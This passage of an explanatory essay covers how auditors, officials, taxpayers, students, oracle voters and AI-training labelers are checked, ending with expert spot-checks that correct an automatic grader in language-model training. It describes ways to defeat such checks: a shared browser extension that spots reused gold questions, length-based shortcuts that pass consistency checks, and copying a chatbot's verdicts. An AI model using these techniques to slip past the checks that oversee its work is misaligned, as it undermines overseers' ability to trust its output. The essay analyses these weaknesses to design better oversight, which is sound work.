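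Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new rules cut that share by about 80%. The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. The size of the reduction is less certain than the change in reporting. A few control plants had extremely high readings, and the estimate falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

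The experiment can't show how much of this was due to the rechecks, because all four changes were made together. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they doubt that some parts would work alone. Rechecks do little if a plant can still hire an auditor known to be lenient, and random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring anything. Duflo and colleagues can rule out better auditors joining the scheme as the explanation, because some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more violations at the plants under the new rules.

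Two weaker pieces of evidence concern the checks themselves. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began, while reports from the other plants stayed about the same. But the researchers also showed each auditor how the pay formula worked by applying it to that auditor's first-year readings, so some of the rise could have come from auditors learning that someone was measuring their accuracy. The second piece of evidence comes from plants under the old rules, where nobody had told auditors to expect rechecks. Audit firms that had recently been rechecked reported more accurately at these plants too, which suggests that they had started to think a recheck could happen anywhere.

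The pay formula also had a weakness that a buyer of reports should avoid. It averaged the positive and negative differences between the auditor's readings and the colleges', so an auditor who overstated one pollutant and understated another could look accurate.

### Certain audits and village meetings

In Gujarat, the regulator checked the auditors. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) instead studied officials who had to account for their own spending, and compared outside audits with oversight by the officials' neighbors. Of the field studies, this one comes closest to comparing trusted checks with information from peers.

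Olken studied a program that gave Indonesian villages money, typically about $8,800, to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A village team bought the materials, hired the workers and reported what it had spent. The team could steal by billing for rocks that never arrived or for labor that villagers had donated. Government auditors normally visited about 4% of projects. Before construction began, Olken arranged for officials in 283 of 608 villages to be told that an audit was certain and that the auditors would read their findings aloud at a public meeting.

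To measure theft, Olken's engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and estimated how much material had gone into it. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken also built four short test roads to find out how much sand and gravel disappears when nobody is stealing. The gap between the resulting cost estimate and the village's accounts was 27.7% of spending on the main road in ordinary villages and 19.2% in villages facing a certain audit. The difference of 8.5 percentage points just misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.058). Including culverts, retaining walls and similar structures, the difference is 9.1 points and statistically significant (p = 0.034). Villages that had already had one audit during construction did no better than those still waiting for theirs, so the reduction seems to have come from the threat of an audit.

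A surprising amount of money still went missing when the chance of an audit was 100%. The auditors don't seem to have been corrupt, because villages they scored poorly on paperwork had more money missing. But they reported some fault in 90% of the villages, usually a procedural fault such as a missing receipt, and hardly ever had proof of theft. When nearly everyone fails a check, failing it is weak evidence that a person stole. In the spot-checking condition, p was at its maximum, but the gain from honesty was small because the audit rarely led to a serious penalty. Missing spending was only about 6% in audited villages whose head faced an election within two years. Olken takes this as a sign that audits and punishments strengthen each other, although the election dates were not randomized for the study.

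The audits also changed whom officials hired, although the auditors examined the accounts and the road, not the list of workers. In audited villages, relatives of village officials became 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the project, and relatives of the project head 14 points more likely, compared with an average of 30% for all households. Olken can't rule out that officials hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard, but favoritism seems more likely. Similarly, if a buyer checks only the grade on an essay, misconduct is likely to shift to the written comments.

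Olken tested community oversight in the same villages. Officials had to defend their accounts at three public meetings, but the village head controlled the invitations, and Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without one. In some villages, the researchers sent out 300 or 500 invitations themselves. In others, they attached an anonymous comment form to the invitations, and someone read out a summary of the answers at the meeting.

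Attendance rose by about 40%, and villagers returned about 140 completed forms per meeting. But the share of missing money fell by only 2 or 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

The average obscures a large effect on wages. Invitations cut missing labor spending from 37% to 18% but did not reduce missing spending on materials, which made up most of the budget. Workers who came to a meeting could demand wages that the team had billed for and never paid them, while nobody had a similar personal stake in the materials. Villagers did know something about the materials, since their suspicions in a separate survey matched overpricing of materials more closely than missing wages. But they lacked a reason to act on what they knew, which payments for reports are supposed to provide.

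Peer information is of little use if the person being judged chooses the peers, so it also mattered who handed out the comment forms. When schoolchildren took them home, missing spending fell by roughly 5 to 9 percentage points. When neighborhood heads distributed them, missing spending didn't fall and the comments were more flattering, apparently because the heads had given the forms to friends of the project.

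Audits that were certain to happen clearly worked better than this form of community oversight. The result is not evidence against peer prediction, however, because nobody paid the villagers, compared their comments with each other or scored them for accuracy. The two treatments also differed greatly in strength. The audit treatment raised the chance of an audit from 4% to 100%, while the community treatment brought roughly 15 more people to a meeting in a village of 2,500 adults, under a program that already relied on public meetings.

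Each audit cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468. A lower audit rate might have been more cost-effective, but Olken did not test any intermediate rates. Auditing a quarter of the villages would have cost roughly a quarter as much, so it would have prevented more theft per dollar if it had achieved more than a quarter of the reduction. Olken thinks this is possible, and cites a 2002 study of call center employees by Daniel Nagin and colleagues in which more monitoring had diminishing returns.

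### Tax returns that an employer can contradict

Outside reports work much better when the person supplying them has no reason to help the cheater. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax agency thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

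The audits found almost no evasion on income that an employer, bank or other third party had also reported to the agency, but a great deal on income that only the taxpayer had reported. Earlier audits and threatening letters led people to declare more of this self-reported income, but had no effect on third-party-reported income because there was almost nothing left to correct.

This is good evidence that cross-comparison works when the two reports come from people who would find it hard to agree on a lie. The agency can then check Ada's wage without already knowing what she earned. An employee would like to report a lower wage, but the employer usually wants to report the full amount because wages reduce its own taxes. A large employer that underreported wages would also have to trust everyone in the payroll office to keep quiet. But when a homeowner pays a builder in cash, both can gain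 from leaving the job off the books, so the agency gets no report at all or, less often, two matching reports that are both wrong.

In output agreement, the two reporters are in the homeowner's position because both earn more by matching and neither loses anything if the answer is false. To copy the Danish arrangement, an instructor would have to find a second reporter who gains from contradicting the first, and two students grading a stranger's essay do not have opposing interests.

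When two reports of a wage differ, the agency can also investigate and charge the tax owed plus a penalty, rather than lowering a payment. The agency uses the comparison to decide where to look, and the possibility of an audit gives people a reason to avoid a mismatch.

However, the two kinds of income weren't randomly assigned, and wages differ from self-employment earnings in many ways, as do the people who receive them. The Danish agency also fills in third-party figures on the return before the taxpayer sees it. Some people may report their wages correctly because changing the number would be reckless, and others because they never edit the form. Audits also miss income that leaves no trace, so the true gap is probably larger than the measured one.

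### Certainty and severity

Becker's argument treats a higher chance of being caught and a harsher penalty as substitutes. Research on crime mostly suggests otherwise. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, that the chance of being caught deters people much more than the length of the sentence does. In *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), the economists Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary found considerable evidence that crime falls when there are more police, and far less evidence that it responds to harsher sentences.

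These reviews support frequent checks with modest penalties, but the options they compare differ somewhat from those a buyer of reports faces. Extra years in prison come at the end of an already long sentence, perhaps a decade after the crime, and many offenders don't know what the sentence would be. A labeler who loses a week's pay for a failed check knows the amount in advance and loses it immediately. Adding police raises the chance of punishment, but an officer standing on the corner also makes some crimes impossible, so it is hard to say how much of the evidence reflects the certainty of punishment alone.

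Studies closer to paid reporting suggest that neither likely audits nor large stakes are enough alone. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely. A higher wage works like a larger stake because it gives an official more to lose. In Indonesia, even certain audits were not enough, because officials could still expect to escape serious punishment. Both results fit a rule in which the two factors multiply, but they don't show whether a 1% chance of losing 25 would work as well as a 25% chance of losing 1.

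People have to believe the audit rate for it to deter them. Olken had the auditors visit one village in each participating subdistrict while the roads were still under construction, mainly to show that the threat of an audit was real. A 1% rate is harder to demonstrate, because most people will never meet anyone who has been checked.

### Spot-checked peer grading in a university course

The example of students grading each other's essays has a real counterpart at the University of British Columbia. Wright, Thornton and Leyton-Brown built a peer review system for a class of about 70 students who wrote an essay every week. In *Mechanical TA* (2015), they describe three years of using it and say that the course would have been impossible with teaching assistants grading every assignment.

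In this system, assistants evaluate the reviews of students who haven't yet shown that they can review well, and only spot-check those of students who have. New students also do "calibration" reviews to gain experience quickly. The assistants' workload falls as students qualify. If each of the 70 students reviewed three essays a week, the assistants would have 210 reviews to evaluate each week at the start of the course. Once everyone had qualified, checking one review in ten would leave them with about 21.

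This schedule gives students an incentive that the basic model leaves out. Students who review well get more freedom, and if failing a spot-check puts them back under supervision, they risk losing that freedom as well as marks. The schedule also lets the assistants spend their time on the reviewers most likely to be wrong.

Gao and colleagues, two of the three of whom had helped build the system, write that it worked effectively in practice. Wright and colleagues present evidence that it supported students' learning. This evidence does not show that spot-checks made students grade more carefully, because no parallel class used peer review without checks or with rewards for agreement. Careful grading could have come from the practice reviews, the early supervision or the students' wish to do well in a small course where the staff knew them.

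Dawson (2015) surveyed attitudes to the system and found that students considered the calibration reviews helpful, but many still doubted their classmates' ability to review, even though the course staff were satisfied with it. Students had mixed opinions on whether peer review helped them learn or write better. Such doubts are a bigger problem for a teacher than for a buyer, because a teacher has to defend each grade to the student who received it.

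The system's successor makes more use of the grades students give each other. *Mechanical TA 2* (Zarkoob and Leyton-Brown, 2024) describes software that estimates how well each student grades, combines the grades accordingly and decides which work the teaching assistants should check. Students can also appeal. The paper presents data from four offerings of a large undergraduate class as evidence that the software works.

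Gao and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this combination of checks and peer comparison, because peer reports help decide where the checks go. *Better Peer Grading through Bayesian Inference* notes that a system that judges graders by comparing them with each other can rate them as skilled merely because they agree. Spot-checks guard against this as long as some are assigned at random, including to essays where all the graders agree. Appeals are a poor substitute, because a student whose essay deserved a lower grade has no reason to complain. If a class agreed to give everyone full marks, no one would appeal.

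### When workers can recognize gold questions

Companies that hire strangers to label data online often can't supervise newcomers the way a teaching assistant can, so they rely on gold questions. Alessandro Checco, Jo Bates and Gianluca Demartini showed in *All That Glitters Is Gold* (2018) that a group of workers can tell these questions from ordinary items, though a single worker usually can't.

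Their method works because buyers reuse gold questions. Suppose a job has 10,000 images, each of which needs labels from three workers, and the buyer has prepared 50 gold questions. Each worker gets 45 ordinary images and five gold ones. If 100 workers share what they have seen, each gold question will have appeared about ten times, but no ordinary image more than three times, so any image that appears a fourth time must be gold. Later workers can then answer the five gold questions carefully, guess the other 45 and get a perfect score.

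Checco and colleagues designed a browser extension that sends each worker's questions to a shared server and warns when a question is probably gold. They tested the detection on data from a real crowdsourcing platform and found that it still worked after various attempts to disguise the gold questions by randomizing or automatically generating them.

The buyer in the example could defeat the counting trick by using each gold question no more than three times. The job needs about 670 workers, who together answer about 3,300 gold questions, so the buyer would need about 1,100 different gold questions instead of 50. That is roughly as many trusted judgments as it would take to check the finished work at the same rate. Reusing gold questions saves expert time, but the repetition that produces the saving also lets workers identify them. Choosing which items to check after the work is finished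 avoids this problem.

The study proves that the attack is possible but does not show that workers use it. The attack works only if many people on the same job install the software, and a buyer who looks only at scores on gold questions would have trouble noticing it. A sudden gap between workers' accuracy on old gold questions and on new ones would be a warning sign.

### Token holders who vote on the truth

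Payment for agreement is also used outside the laboratory, sometimes with millions of dollars depending on the answer. On Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, a computer program holds the money and pays the winners, but it can't determine outcomes by itself. Disputed outcomes can go to a secret vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA, with votes weighted by the number of tokens each holder has committed. Voters who side with the majority earn a reward, and the others lose a small fraction of their tokens.

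Such a system is called an *oracle*, and this one uses output agreement with unequal votes. Its designers hope that the truth is the easiest answer for strangers to agree on. Owning the token is also supposed to encourage voters to be honest, since it could lose its value if the oracle became known for false answers.

In March 2025, Polymarket users had about $7 million in bets on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. On March 25, a vote by token holders settled the market as "yes", although no deal had been signed. The two governments did not sign one until April 30. According to press reports, a single holder cast about five million tokens through three accounts, roughly a quarter of all the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against what its users expected and against its own clarification of the rules, but refused to give refunds.

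Many traders called this an attack by someone who had bet on "yes". A holder with a quarter of the votes needs only a third of the remaining votes to win, and the penalty for losing is tiny compared with the sums that can be at stake. If the oracle took 0.1% of the tokens of those in the minority, a holder with five million would risk 5,000. Others replied that the large holders who settled the question vote in every dispute and didn't bet on Polymarket at all. By this account, the voters had simply followed what looked like the winning side to collect the reward and avoid the penalty.

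The voting record can't show whether voters were bribed or conforming, because both produce the same votes. The right remedy depends on the cause. To resist an attacker, the oracle needs larger penalties or a limit on how many votes one person can control. But larger penalties would make conformity worse, because honest voters in the minority would have more to lose.

A bigger dispute followed in July 2025. More than $200 million had been bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. He had appeared at a NATO summit in June in a black jacket and matching trousers, which several news outlets called a suit. The token holders decided that it wasn't one. This case is weaker evidence against the voting rule, because the question was vague and clothing experts might have disagreed about it too. UMA responded to criticism in August by allowing only approved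 accounts to propose outcomes. That should reduce the number of bad proposals, but it doesn't change how voters earn their rewards.

Neither case gives an error rate. Most markets on Polymarket settle without a vote, and the few that reach one are unusually contentious. Nobody knows how often a vote has produced the wrong result without attracting attention. Finding out would require someone with no stake in the results to judge a random sample of past votes.

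## Checking the people who label AI training data

Checking a sample of past votes would show how often token holders get an outcome wrong, because the outcome of a bet is usually a fact. But companies that train language models pay for judgments that often have no correct answer. A labeler reads a prompt and two possible responses and picks the better one. The company uses many of these *preference labels* to train a *reward model*, which predicts which response people would prefer. It then trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the labels.

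Meta, OpenAI and similar companies buy much of this work through labeling firms. One of them, Mercor, told thousands of contractors that a large project for Meta was ending, according to Business Insider. The similar project that replaced it paid $16 an hour, $5 less than before. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier, another labeling firm, and its competitors. Nearly all of the contractors wrote prompts or evaluated models' responses. An hourly wage doesn't depend on the quality of the work, so until someone notices, a labeler who clicks at random earns as much as one who reads the material.

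### Why disagreeing with an expert proves little

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, studied how a company can tell whether a labeler is paying attention. They point out that two careful people can prefer different responses. A companion paper, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of two responses to "What is the history of the bed?" Both go from simple ancient platforms to modern adjustable beds, and neither is clearly better. The company also can't judge a labeler by the finished language model, because the training data mixes many people's work and often includes labels from AI.

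In their model, a labeler pays attention to a share *a* of the pairs and flips a coin on the rest. If 70% of the public would prefer the first response, an attentive labeler picks it with probability 0.7. Let p be that probability for a given pair, and let q be the probability that the expert picks the first response. The chance that the labeler and the expert agree is

1/2 + 2 × a × (p − 1/2) × (q − 1/2)

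The average of this over all pairs is (1 + c × a)/2, where c is the average of 4 × (p − 1/2) × (q − 1/2). The value of c is near 1 if nearly everyone, including the expert, prefers the same response, and near 0 if most pairs are close calls.

Suppose Ada now labels pairs of responses, and the company will accept a 10% chance of wrongly accusing her and a 10% chance of wrongly clearing her. The number of labels the expert has to inspect is roughly:

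| Chance that an attentive person, or the expert, picks the more popular response | Agreement if Ada is fully attentive | Checks to tell her from someone who always flips a coin | Checks to tell her from someone who is attentive 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 13 | 265 |
| 75% | 62.5% | 100 | 2,500 |
| 60% | 52% | 4,100 | 100,000 |

Real datasets mix clear pairs with close ones. Liu and colleagues calculated the smallest possible error on four of them, even for an inspector who knew how the public would split on every pair. On three of the four, the inspector needed roughly 100 to 500 labels per labeler to reduce the error to a reasonable level. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner. If a labeler produces 1,000 labels a week and the company wants a weekly assessment, an expert has to redo a few hundred of those labels each week. Liu and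 colleagues remark that a company with the budget for this could hire the experts to do the labeling, but would then need a way to check the experts.

That estimate is for a company that wants to know how attentive each person was. Motivating people can take much less checking, because the spot-checking condition depends only on how much attention raises the expected reward. On the clearest pairs in the table, attention raises agreement with the expert by 0.32. If attending to each pair takes effort worth 0.06, as reading an essay did, checking 19 labels in 1,000 is enough at a stake of 10. Close calls are a problem for this approach too. When people split 60 to 40, attention raises agreement by only 0.02, and the stake would have to be 3 even if the expert checked every label.

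### Asking the same person twice

Liu and colleagues propose replacing the expert with the labeler. The company puts some pairs into Ada's batch twice and counts how often she gives the same answer. If she flips a coin, she repeats herself half the time. If she is attentive, she nearly always does, even if her taste is unusual. The chance that her two answers match is

(1 + (1 − d) × a) / 2

where d is the share of pairs on which even an attentive person would effectively guess the second time. This has the same form as the formula for the expert, with 1 − d in place of c, so repetition is more informative than the expert when 1 − d is greater than c.

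If d is 0.02, a value Liu and colleagues use in their calculations, about 30 repeated pairs are enough to tell full attention from 80% attention. If d is 0.2, about 120 are enough. Both are well below the 265 expert checks needed on even the clearest pairs, and the repeats take only the labeler's time.

How well this method works depends on why people disagree. Suppose the public splits 60 to 40 on a pair. If everyone has a firm opinion, attentive labelers will give the same answer twice and the method works well. But if everyone is torn and picks the first response 60% of the time, an attentive labeler gives the same answer twice only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, which is no better than comparing the labeler with the expert. Liu and colleagues treat d as a single number that doesn't depend on how close the pair is, but someone comparing two nearly identical histories of the bed might choose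 differently a day later.

They also assume that Ada is attentive to a pair either both times or neither time. If her lapses were independent and she was attentive 80% of the time, her answers would match on about 81% of repeats instead of 89%. The lapses would be easier to detect, but the company would underestimate how attentive she was.

### The labeler who always picks the longer response

A more serious problem is the assumption that careless labelers choose at random. Suppose Ada doesn't read the responses and always picks the longer one. She gives the same answer whenever she sees a pair again, so she scores 100%, while an attentive labeler scores 99% if d is 0.02 and 90% if d is 0.2. If the company pays for consistency, it will pay Ada more than the labelers who read the responses.

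A labeler who always picks the response on the left is easier to catch, because the company can swap the two responses the second time. Swapping them won't catch a labeler who always picks the longer one. By repeating comparisons, the company can tell that a labeler is following some rule, but not which rule. Repetition therefore has the same weakness as output agreement, and the weakness is more severe because Ada can coordinate with herself perfectly.

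Expert checks are much better at catching Ada, who always picks the longer response. If length has nothing to do with quality, she agrees with the expert half the time, and about 13 checks on clear pairs will expose her. If the expert prefers the longer response 65% of the time, it takes about 40. A company could therefore use repeated pairs to find people who click at random and a few dozen expert checks to find people who always follow a shortcut.

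But this combination misses a labeler who reads 80% of the pairs and picks the longer response on the rest. That labeler is as consistent as anyone, so repeating pairs doesn't help detect the shortcut, and the expert again needs about 265 checks. Self-consistency therefore helps only with carelessness that looks random.

### How the number of checks affects pay

Liu and colleagues also ask how much the company loses because it can't observe attention directly. If it could, it would pay Ada exactly enough for the level of attention it wanted. In practice, her pay depends on a limited number of checks, and so partly on luck. Because she dislikes risk, the company has to pay her extra for bearing it.

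Two simple contracts tie a labeler's pay to checks of their work. A *binary contract* pays a base salary plus a bonus if the labeler passes at least a set number of checks. A *linear contract* pays in proportion to the share of checks passed. With n checks, the company's shortfall from the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the binary contract and 1/n under the linear one. Going from 100 checks to 1,000 therefore cuts the shortfall by about 74% under the binary contract and 90% under the linear one. The 1/n rate is provably the best that any contract can achieve.

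The bonus does worse because people adjust to the pass mark. Suppose Ada gets a bonus if she gives the same answer both times on at least 90% of the repeated pairs, and her attentive answers never change. If she pays attention 80% of the time, she will score 90% on average. To be 99% sure of the bonus with 100 repeated pairs, she has to pay attention about 90% of the time. With 1,000 pairs, the test is more accurate, so she can be just as sure while paying attention only about 84% of the time.

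The company can raise the mark, but Ada will again settle just above it, where she still has a small chance of missing the bonus. In an ordinary statistical test, the thing being tested doesn't react, and the chance of error falls exponentially as the sample grows. The economist Mira Frick and colleagues showed in 2023 that bonuses can achieve this rate when workers choose from a short list of effort levels. If Ada could be attentive only 80% or 100% of the time, she couldn't ease off by a few points. But attention can vary by small amounts, so the slower rate seems more realistic.

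Linear pay has no target score to aim for, but according to the companion paper, it gives the company less control over how attentive labelers are. It also works badly when the checks are uninformative. Suppose Ada labels 1,000 pairs, full attention takes effort she values at $100, and an expert checks 100 labels. On the clearest pairs in the table, the company has to pay her about $3 for each percentage point by which her agreement exceeds 50%, and luck typically moves her pay by about $12. On pairs that split people 60 to 40, the company has to pay $50 per point, and luck moves her pay by about $250, so she would often owe the company money.

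This helps explain why Zhang and Schoenebeck, who don't allow pay to fall below zero, found that paying in proportion to scores cost far more than paying by rank. Liu and colleagues assume a range of wages wide enough to make the linear contract feasible.

The results also depend on labelers disliking risk. If Ada cares only about her average pay and payments have no limit, the company reaches the ideal with even one check. Liu and colleagues point this out, and the reasoning is the same as in Becker's argument for rare checks and large fines.

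### Gold questions for preference data

If close calls make checks uninformative, the company can check only clear pairs. The companion paper derives two criteria for choosing gold questions. The questions should have certain answers, so that a wrong answer is evidence of carelessness rather than unusual taste. The questions should also resemble the other items and come from the same source, so that labelers treat them the same way. Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions, partly because labelers who share information can recognize a small set.

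The company uses an existing reward model to find clear pairs cheaply. The model scores each response, and the difference between the scores gives the probability that people would prefer the first. A difference of 0 means 50%, a difference of 2.2 means 90%, and a difference of 9.2 means 99.99%. The company takes the pairs with probabilities furthest from 50%, and experts can then discard any that seem unsuitable. In most cases in a test on six datasets, the reward model matched the recorded preference on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most confident about.

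The two criteria conflict. The most one-sided tenth of the pairs differs by definition from the rest, and labelers may notice. A labeler who reads quickly, answers the obvious pairs correctly and guesses on the hard ones would pass every gold question. The company would then have poor labels on the pairs where it most needs human judgment.

Liu and colleagues tried out their gold questions with 90 people on Prolific. Each person looked at nine pairs of responses and chose the safer one in each. Two of the nine were gold questions, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the gold questions looked like the others. For the other 45, the same two pairs came with an instruction such as "Please select Response 1 to receive the bonus." Accuracy on the seven ordinary pairs was:

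| | Got both gold questions right | Got at least one wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Gold questions with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that ordinary-looking gold questions identify good labelers better. This is plausible, since someone can follow a written instruction without judging anything, but the experiment is too small to establish it. Even if each group of 45 had split evenly between passes and failures, the gap between 11.1 and 7.0 would have a standard error of about five points, larger than the gap.

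The experiment also can't show that gold questions make people more careful, because everyone had both gold questions and a bonus. The seven ordinary pairs had fairly clear answers, so the results are weak evidence of how labelers handle pairs with less clear answers.

### How common chatbot use is

A labeler who pastes both responses into a chatbot and copies its choice can get past most of these checks. Chatbots tend to give the same verdict when shown the same pair again, so the labeler looks consistent. They also tend to be right about the obvious pairs that a reward model would select as gold questions. And because labelers can all get the chatbot's verdict with little effort, peer comparison rewards them for copying it.

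News reports from 2026 show that contractors for leading AI companies use AI to do their work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that several of the thousands of contractors who help improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for this. *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (Tech Times UK, 2026) adds that agencies managing more than 10,000 contractors audit them for such shortcuts. In July, *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* (Benja, 2026) summarized a *New Scientist* investigation that found many AI trainers using chatbots against their employers' rules. None of these reports gives a rate, and the dismissals include only people who were caught.

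The best recent measurement of suspected AI use comes from surveys rather than labeling. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid 250 people in July and August 2025 to answer questions about drones and privacy, and recorded their keystrokes. They suspected AI use when participants copied the questions and pasted in outside text, pasted something for every open-ended question, or admitted using AI. On Prolific, 8% of participants met one of these criteria, compared with 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

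The gap between the two websites is so large that a single figure for "crowdworkers" would mean little. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together or were the same person. This is a problem for using peer prediction on Mechanical Turk, because the method relies on reporters who don't coordinate.

Asking people whether they used a chatbot isn't reliable. All of the Prolific participants denied using AI, including those whose pasting looked suspicious. Attempts to prevent AI use had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use AI, they found no suspected cases among 50 people, compared with four in 50 without the request. That difference could easily be due to chance. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants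 may still have used AI, while 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* that 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers had seen signs of AI use. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years of experience. These figures don't measure how many workers used AI. Almost a third of the 44 gave high similarity between workers' answers as a sign. Peer prediction would have rewarded the agreement that these researchers took as evidence of cheating.

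Nearly two-thirds of the 44 also mentioned unusually fast completion. But the suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's study took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for other people, although that difference wasn't statistically significant. A buyer who rejects only the fastest work may therefore miss many of them.

Both studies looked at written answers, and it's unclear how far their findings apply to preference labels. Choosing a response takes one click, so copying a chatbot's choice saves less effort than having it write a paragraph. But copying a choice also leaves no pasted text to detect. Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI users got a multiple-choice comprehension question right only 67% of the time, compared with 91% for others, even though the leading chatbots all answered it correctly. They suspect these people used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly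 through the rest. If labelers behave the same way, random clicking may still be a bigger problem than chatbots.

Some companies also deliberately use AI in labeling. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to collect preference data, includes instructions about language models in its guidelines for human annotators. A buyer who allows AI use has to say clearly which uses count as cheating.

### Correcting peer scores for the chatbot

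Zhang and colleagues, who study crowdsourced data corrupted by language models, propose a way to remove the chatbot's influence from peer prediction. The buyer asks a chatbot to label the same items and groups them by its answers. The buyer then scores people within each group in the usual chance-corrected way, so the correction uses only items to which the chatbot gave the same label.

Suppose Ada and Max both copy a chatbot that prefers the first response in half the pairs. Under the ordinary rule, they earn 0.50 for no work, as they did when they graded essays by length. If we score only the pairs where the chatbot chose the first response, they earn nothing, because they both chose it every time and so agree on different pairs as often as on the same pair.

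Careful labelers keep part of their score, because they sometimes agree with each other about where the chatbot is wrong. If each of them is right 80% of the time, and so is the chatbot's usual verdict, with independent mistakes, the average scores are:

| | Ordinary rule | Corrected rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both judge carefully | 0.18 | 0.12–0.13 |
| Both copy a chatbot whose verdicts never vary | 0.50 | 0 |
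| Both copy a chatbot that departs from its usual verdict 5% of the time | 0.41 | 0.08 |

The last row matters because chatbots don't always give the same answer twice. The buyer's copy of the answers then differs slightly from the labelers' copies, which leaves some of the labelers' agreement uncorrected. If careful work costs 0.06, copying still pays slightly more. The buyer can make careful work pay more by raising all payments by about 20%, whereas no increase would be enough under the ordinary rule.

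Zhang and colleagues tested how closely real labels fit these assumptions, using five language models, social media comments that workers had rated for toxicity, and 10,461 preference comparisons. One set of a model's answers never fully explained the correlation between its other answers. But two people still agreed with each other more than the model's answers could explain. When the buyer and the cheaters used the same model, this remaining agreement was stronger than the remaining agreement between a person and the model. When they used different models, the correction often worked much less well. A buyer who doesn't know which chatbot labelers are using can compute each labeler's score against several chatbots and keep the lowest.

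They then replaced some of the real workers with simulated cheaters, some of whom copied GPT-4 while others guessed or mostly gave the most common answer. The table shows how often a randomly chosen real worker scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater, averaged over different mixtures of cheaters:

| | Preference comparisons | Toxicity ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 65% | 60% |
| Ordinary chance-corrected rule | 70% | 89% |
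| Corrected rule | 85% | 91% |

The correction helped a great deal with preference data but very little with toxicity data, where the ordinary rule already worked well. In the worst tenth of mixtures for preference data, the ordinary rule ranked honest workers above cheaters 43% of the time or less. The corrected rule did so more than 75% of the time in nine mixtures out of ten. Chatbot labels for half the items were enough for the corrected rule to beat the ordinary one in almost every case.

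These tests measure detection rather than incentives, because the simulated cheaters couldn't respond to the scores. Zhang and colleagues also treated all the original workers as honest, though some may not have been. Their theory also covers people who form a careful opinion and then blend it with the chatbot's answer to raise their score. This part of the theory holds only if the buyer's chatbot labels account for nearly all of the correlation between the cheaters' chatbot answers, and between those answers and the truth. The tests on real labels showed that this condition is too strong to hold in practice, which suggests that catching this kind of manipulation may require a substantial number of checks against the truth.

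Better chatbots will weaken the correction, and all five models in the study date from 2024 or earlier. In the example, raising the chatbot's accuracy from 80% to 95% cuts careful labelers' corrected score from 0.12 to 0.03, so the buyer has to pay more than three times as much per point. If the chatbot is always right, the correction leaves nothing to reward. The buyer could then use the chatbot for factual questions, but would still need people to answer questions about what they prefer.

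Trusted judgments can catch labelers who copy a chatbot if the buyer chooses gold questions on which experts agree and the chatbot is wrong. Selecting questions by a reward model's confidence is likely to exclude these, so experts have to find them by hand. If the chatbot is wrong on 5% of clear pairs, the experts must judge about 1,000 clear pairs to find 50 such questions, and they may have to start again when labelers switch to a newer model.

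## Expert checks on the outputs and judgments of AI models

Much of a language model's training uses no labels from people. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and the training process makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The model is the reporter in this setting, and the training reward serves as its payment. The grader is often another language model, which costs very little to run but makes mistakes. An expert makes fewer mistakes but can check only a few attempts.

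### Correcting a cheap grader

The company can use the expert to correct the grader. Suppose the expert checks each output with probability p, and a random draw decides which ones after the model has produced them. The reward for an unchecked output is the grader's score. For a checked output, it is

reward = grader's score + (expert's score − grader's score) / p

Suppose the grader gives a report 0.9 because it sounds authoritative, the expert would give it 0.4, and the expert checks 1% of outputs. The report earns 0.9 if nobody checks it, and 0.9 − 0.5/0.01 = −49.1 if the expert does. On average it earns 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × (−49.1) = 0.4, which is the expert's score. The average equals the expert's score however bad the grader is, and at any checking rate above zero.

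The drawback is noise. The correction adds a variance of

(1 − p)/p × (grader's error)²

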